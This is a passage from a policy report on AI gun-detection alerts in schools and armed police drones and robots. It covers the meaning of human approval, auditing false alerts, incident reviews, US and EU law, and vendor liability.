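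An operator's approval can add almost no evidence that the target is an attacker. Suppose that one in five of the people the software flags is a real attacker. If the operator approves 99% of the real attackers and 95% of the others, approval raises the chance that the target is an attacker only from 20% to about 21%. An operator who can check a second camera and speak to police inside the building might approve 95% of the real attackers and 5% of the others, and approval would then raise the chance to about 83%. Both operators satisfy the rule "a person must approve", but even the second operator's approval leaves the chance below the 95% that the invented school district required before anyone fired.

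An approval can also go out of date. An article in Just Security discusses whether a swarm of drones may still hunt a tank formation that a commander selected 20 minutes earlier if the tanks have since scattered. In a school, an approval could go out of date within seconds. Suppose the operator approves a boy in a gray hoodie as the target, a crowd runs past, and the drone starts tracking someone else in a gray hoodie. The Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to stop or get approval again if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its operator intended. A police drone should have to do the same whenever it loses sight of the person.

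A buyer can test whether an approval depends on the facts that matter by showing two groups of operators the same staged footage of an armed man, at normal speed. One group hears on the police radio that a plain-clothes officer matching his description is in the building, and the other group gets no such message. If both groups approve force equally often, the approval step does nothing to protect that officer.

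## Approving, auditing and stopping a system

A council or school board has the most power to demand such tests before it signs a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Once a system is running, the people who bought it have reasons to defend it. After the Oviedo lockdown, the company and the school district both counted the alert as a success.

### Conditions before purchase

The contract should list every response that each kind of alert may trigger, and forbid all others. For example, an alert straight from the software might only send a picture to a reviewer, while one that a reviewer has confirmed might also lock the nearest doors. Changing the list should require the same public vote as the purchase. Otherwise, a software update that connects the cameras to a drone could turn a system for locking doors into one that uses force, or a police department could rewrite the rules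 on its own, as New Orleans police did with their drone manual.

The buyer also needs to set a maximum rate of false alerts, and the easiest limit to enforce is a number of needless armed responses per year. Suppose a district with 100 schools accepts five. It shouldn't wait until the end of the year to check whether the system is within that limit. If the long-run average were five a year, the chance of four or more in any given quarter would be only about 4%. A fourth needless response in a quarter is therefore a good reason to stop the system and investigate.

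Reviewers could meet the limit on false alerts by cancelling every alert, so the contract should also set a minimum score in staged tests. New York's ShotSpotter contract had the opposite flaw because it penalized missed shootings but not false alerts.

The staged tests should cover the whole chain, from what the software flags, through what the reviewer decides, to what an officer in a parked patrol car hears on the radio. Reviewers and officers need to know beforehand that tests will take place that day. The buyer should repeat the tests after each major software update, because a new version may make different mistakes.

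Approval should also expire, for example after a year unless the board votes to renew it. The system's supporters then have to produce results, whereas a permanent approval leaves critics to prove that something is wrong.

### Records to keep while the system runs

The log needs an entry for every alert, with its outcome and the name of anyone who cancelled it. It should also record overrides, in which someone acts against the decision of the person in charge of the alert. For example, a principal might call the police about a cancelled alert, or a dispatcher might refuse to send officers after a confirmed one. A log of cancellations alone would have made the Kenwood alert look like a success, because staff cancelled it within two minutes.

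The district should publish the totals every quarter, along with the reviewers' results on planted test alerts, but keep images of students private. Someone independent of both the vendor and the district's safety office should check the log. Much of what the public knows about Baltimore County's alerts comes from a state inspector general.

### A worked audit

Suppose a district publishes its figures for the first year. The vendor's reviewers forwarded 2,000 alerts, and the district's staff sent the police 12 times. Officers found one real gun and held two people at gunpoint.

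| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often did a forwarded alert lead to a gun? | 1 ÷ 2,000 | 0.05% |
| How often did a police dispatch lead to a gun? | 1 ÷ 12 | 8.3% |
| How many needless dispatches were there for each needed one? | 11 ÷ 1 | 11 |
| How many people did police hold at gunpoint for each gun found? | 2 ÷ 1 | 2 |

The district staff's checks were useful, raising the share of real guns from one in 2,000 to one in 12. But that still left 11 needless dispatches for each needed one, which would look like a clear failure if the board had decided to accept at most four.

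One year is not enough to prove that fewer than one dispatch in five leads to a gun. If the long-run rate were one in five, a year of 12 dispatches would still lead to at most one gun about 27% of the time. Three such years, with three guns in 36 dispatches, would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of three or fewer at that rate is about 5%.

The board can act on the cases of the two people held at gunpoint without waiting three years, because investigators can look for the cause of each one now. The audit should show whether police stopped them together, since a single stop may point to one bad message, while separate stops are more likely to reflect a faulty procedure. It should also show whether either of them had the gun and, if not, who did, because a security guard's pistol would be a real gun but not a threat.

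As in Baltimore County, the figures don't show how many guns the system missed. They would be the same whether one person or four carried a visible gun past a camera that year.

Some of the missed guns may be in the log as alerts that a reviewer wrongly cancelled. Rechecking the 1,988 alerts that the district's staff cancelled would take about 33 hours at a minute each, and is well worth doing. The vendor's reviewers will have cancelled far more. If they filtered out 96% of the software's flags, as in Baltimore County, they cancelled about 48,000. An auditor who checked 3,000 of these at random and found no gun could conclude only that probably fewer than one in 1,000 of them showed a gun, which still allows for as many as 48.

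The log does not record guns that the software failed to flag. Staged tests can show how often the software misses a replica, and a teacher may report a gun that the cameras should have caught, but neither shows how many real guns the system missed.

### What to do after an incident

An incident review should start automatically, whether or not anyone admits a mistake, when armed officers or machines stop, search or hurt someone because of an alert and find no threat. The same should happen when the detector misses a real gun.

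The district's first job is to save the evidence, because many security systems record over old video within weeks. Investigators need:

- the original image and video, since a screenshot may leave out the alert's status
- the score, the threshold and the software version in use that day
- every message, with the times at which each person received and opened it
- the dispatcher's recordings and the officers' body-camera footage.

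They should also compare the clocks on the camera, phone and dispatch computer, which can easily differ by a minute or two. That is enough to make a cancellation appear to come after a call to the police. The dispatcher's recording matters because, as Paul Taylor's experiment suggested, officers may not realize that a message influenced them.

The district should then suspend armed responses based on an alert alone, whether by officers or an armed machine, until it knows the cause. The cameras can go on alerting staff, who can still lock doors and look for themselves, and anyone who sees a gun can still call 911. The suspension could delay the response to a real attack that nobody has seen yet, so it should last no longer than necessary.

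One named official should be able to impose the suspension at once. Only the board should be able to lift it, and only after reading a written explanation and seeing the remedy pass a test. If investigators can't find the cause, the board should vote in public on whether to accept the risk.

When the system misses a gun, cutting the link between detection and armed response would only slow the next response. Instead, staff and guards need to hear immediately where the cameras work badly, so that they stop relying on them there.

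### American law on armed drones and robots

A 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows it. The term covers anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury, which plainly includes a gun, but lawyers could dispute whether it includes pepper spray. Guariglia told 404 Media that he didn't see how police could legally arm drones. He is probably right about guns outdoors. But the law doesn't cover ground robots, and the FAA generally doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, where the school drones would mostly operate.

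The *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), a Senate bill from April 2026, would give police a way to get permission to use drones with nonlethal weapons. It reaffirms the ban but orders the FAA to test these drones against active shooters. Some of the weapons could still be "dangerous" under existing law, because the bill defines a nonlethal weapon by its design and intended effects. The FAA would have to start writing approval rules within 60 days of reporting on the trial, even if the trial went badly.

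The bill's limits are tighter than its sponsor suggests. Senator Jim Justice's office gives a hostage situation as an example of when police might use the drones. The text requires someone to be killing people or trying to, so it probably wouldn't allow their use against a hostage-taker who isn't attacking anyone. The National Police Association supports the House version. The Droning Company, a trade site, reported that endorsement and wrongly wrote that current law generally keeps police from using drones in federal airspace. Many agencies already fly them there with federal waivers.

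Illinois has banned armed police drones since June 2023. Police there may not put a firearm, a chemical irritant or any other "lethal or non-lethal" weapon on a drone, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Use of weapons*. That rules out pepper spray and Tasers, but it is less clear whether it rules out ramming, in which the drone itself is the weapon.

The Illinois ban applies only to law enforcement agencies, so it doesn't cover a company's pilots. The *Drone Safety and Interference Prevention Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly that February, would forbid private operators from arming drones. But it excludes government bodies, so neither the ban nor the bill might cover a school district that had its own civilian staff fly armed drones.

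Other states have considered different exceptions. LegiList's *S 3049* (2025) describes a New York bill that would stop police from using armed robots, surveillance robots and unarmed robots that might injure someone. The bill was in committee in January 2026. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a Massachusetts bill that would exempt police bomb squads and a Montana bill that would also apply to local police. Depending on its wording, a bomb-squad exception might allow a robot like the one that carried explosives in Dallas.

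In October 2026 the Atlanta City Council adopted the H.A.L.T. (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) Act, which restricts what the city may acquire. Council member Liliana Bakhtiari had proposed it only weeks earlier, according to Rough Draft Atlanta's *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (2026).

Reports differ on how much the act covers. *‘Robots with guns’* (Abusaid, 2026) describes a ban on AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight. In *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (Doudna, 2026), Bakhtiari expects the act to cover Taser drones too. A Taser drone that an officer fires is less-lethal and has human oversight, so the ban Abusaid describes would not cover it. If a city copies the act, its own ban should name such drones. It should also cover services, because a ban on buying or accepting machines might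 not stop the city from hiring a company that flies its own.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules for the people who check alerts. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of. Awareness helps only a little, judging by Linda Skitka's experiments. Article 26 may help more, because it requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

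Whether a gun detector counts as high-risk depends partly on what happens after it sends an alert. The act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching police and other emergency services and prioritizing calls. A detector that sends officers to a school probably belongs on that list, while one that only alerts a guard may not.

The act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells the same detector to an army and a police force would still have to comply with the act for police use.

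The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. European buyers should check the current text of the act, but they can write the same duties into a contract now.

### A full ban or permission under conditions

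EFF renewed its call for a ban in November 2026. In June, it had said that a ban should cover both drones and ground robots, and any bodily harm they cause, including by pepper spray, Taser or ramming. It also said that cities should not buy armed machines or use multi-purpose ones to hurt people.

Each of these demands covers a case that a narrower rule would miss. Illinois's ban covers only drones, and San Francisco's covers only deadly force. A ban on buying armed robots would not have stopped the Dallas police, who attached explosives to a robot they already had.

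The police case for exceptions is strongest when an armed man has barricaded himself in a house. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this argument in September 2024 when he vetoed a bill that would have banned armed robots with no exception for the police. He wrote that officers sometimes use robots with less-lethal force to drive such suspects into the open, according to POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). If a robot carries tear gas into the house, no officer has to go near the door, and the man is more likely to survive than in a gunfight.

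EFF mainly replies that police come to use equipment meant for extreme cases in everyday ones. *Police Robots*, a model policy from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, takes a middle position and favors regulation that keeps the benefits of robots while reducing the harm. The Policing Project also warns supporters of armed robots that, without proper rules, an accident could turn the public against all police robots, including those used for search and rescue.

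Conditions are useful only if they rule something out. San Francisco's 2022 draft policy allowed deadly force by robot when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed the other options for using force, which left nearly everything to the commander's judgment. A better rule would require that a commander be at the scene, that witnesses have identified the suspect, and that the suspect have a chance to surrender unless he is still shooting. It would require police to publicly report every use, and it would expire unless the council renewed it.

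Police at a siege don't need a threat detector, so a council can allow a robot with tear gas there but forbid any armed machine to act on an automated alert. If the council doubts that it could hold the police to those conditions, a full ban is probably safer, because sieges are rare and officers have other ways to end them.

### Who pays for false alerts and missed guns

Omnilert faces lawsuits over both false alerts and missed threats. In the Kenwood suit of November 2026, four students are seeking compensatory and punitive damages for a false alert. Matthews reports that their claims include false imprisonment, and Simpson reports that the defendants include the principal and a school safety officer.

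By May 2026, a student injured at Antioch High School had sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained its system there, according to Matthews. The complaint alleges that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera position, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility. No court has established the claims in either case.

One suit gives Omnilert a reason to forward more alerts and the other a reason to forward fewer, so what it forwards will depend on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a missed gun costs a company $10 million, while forwarding a false alert costs it $10,000 on average, because nearly all false alerts hurt nobody. By the arithmetic of the action threshold, the company saves money by forwarding any alert with more than a 0.1% chance of being real. If suits like Kenwood's raised the average cost of a false alert to $100,000,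 the threshold would rise to about 1%. A council would probably choose neither threshold, because the company counts only what it has to pay.

School staff feel the same two pressures. A principal who has seen a colleague sued for passing on a false alert may hesitate to pass on the next alert, which might be real. If the principal hesitates and somebody dies, the family may sue over the delay.

Taxpayers or a public insurer usually pay the damages a school board or police department owes. Baltimore County set aside $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring, or about $5 per student, according to Matthews. One large damages award could exceed several years of fees, so vendors have a strong reason to ask for a contract that makes the district cover their losses. The district should refuse and insist that the vendor pay for its own reviewers' mistakes and carry enough insurance to do so.

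The contract can also reduce the conflict between the two kinds of lawsuit by setting both a limit on false alerts and a minimum score in staged tests. It should include a map of the places where the cameras are unlikely to detect a gun. The vendor could then show that it had disclosed these weaknesses, and the district would know where it still needs a guard.
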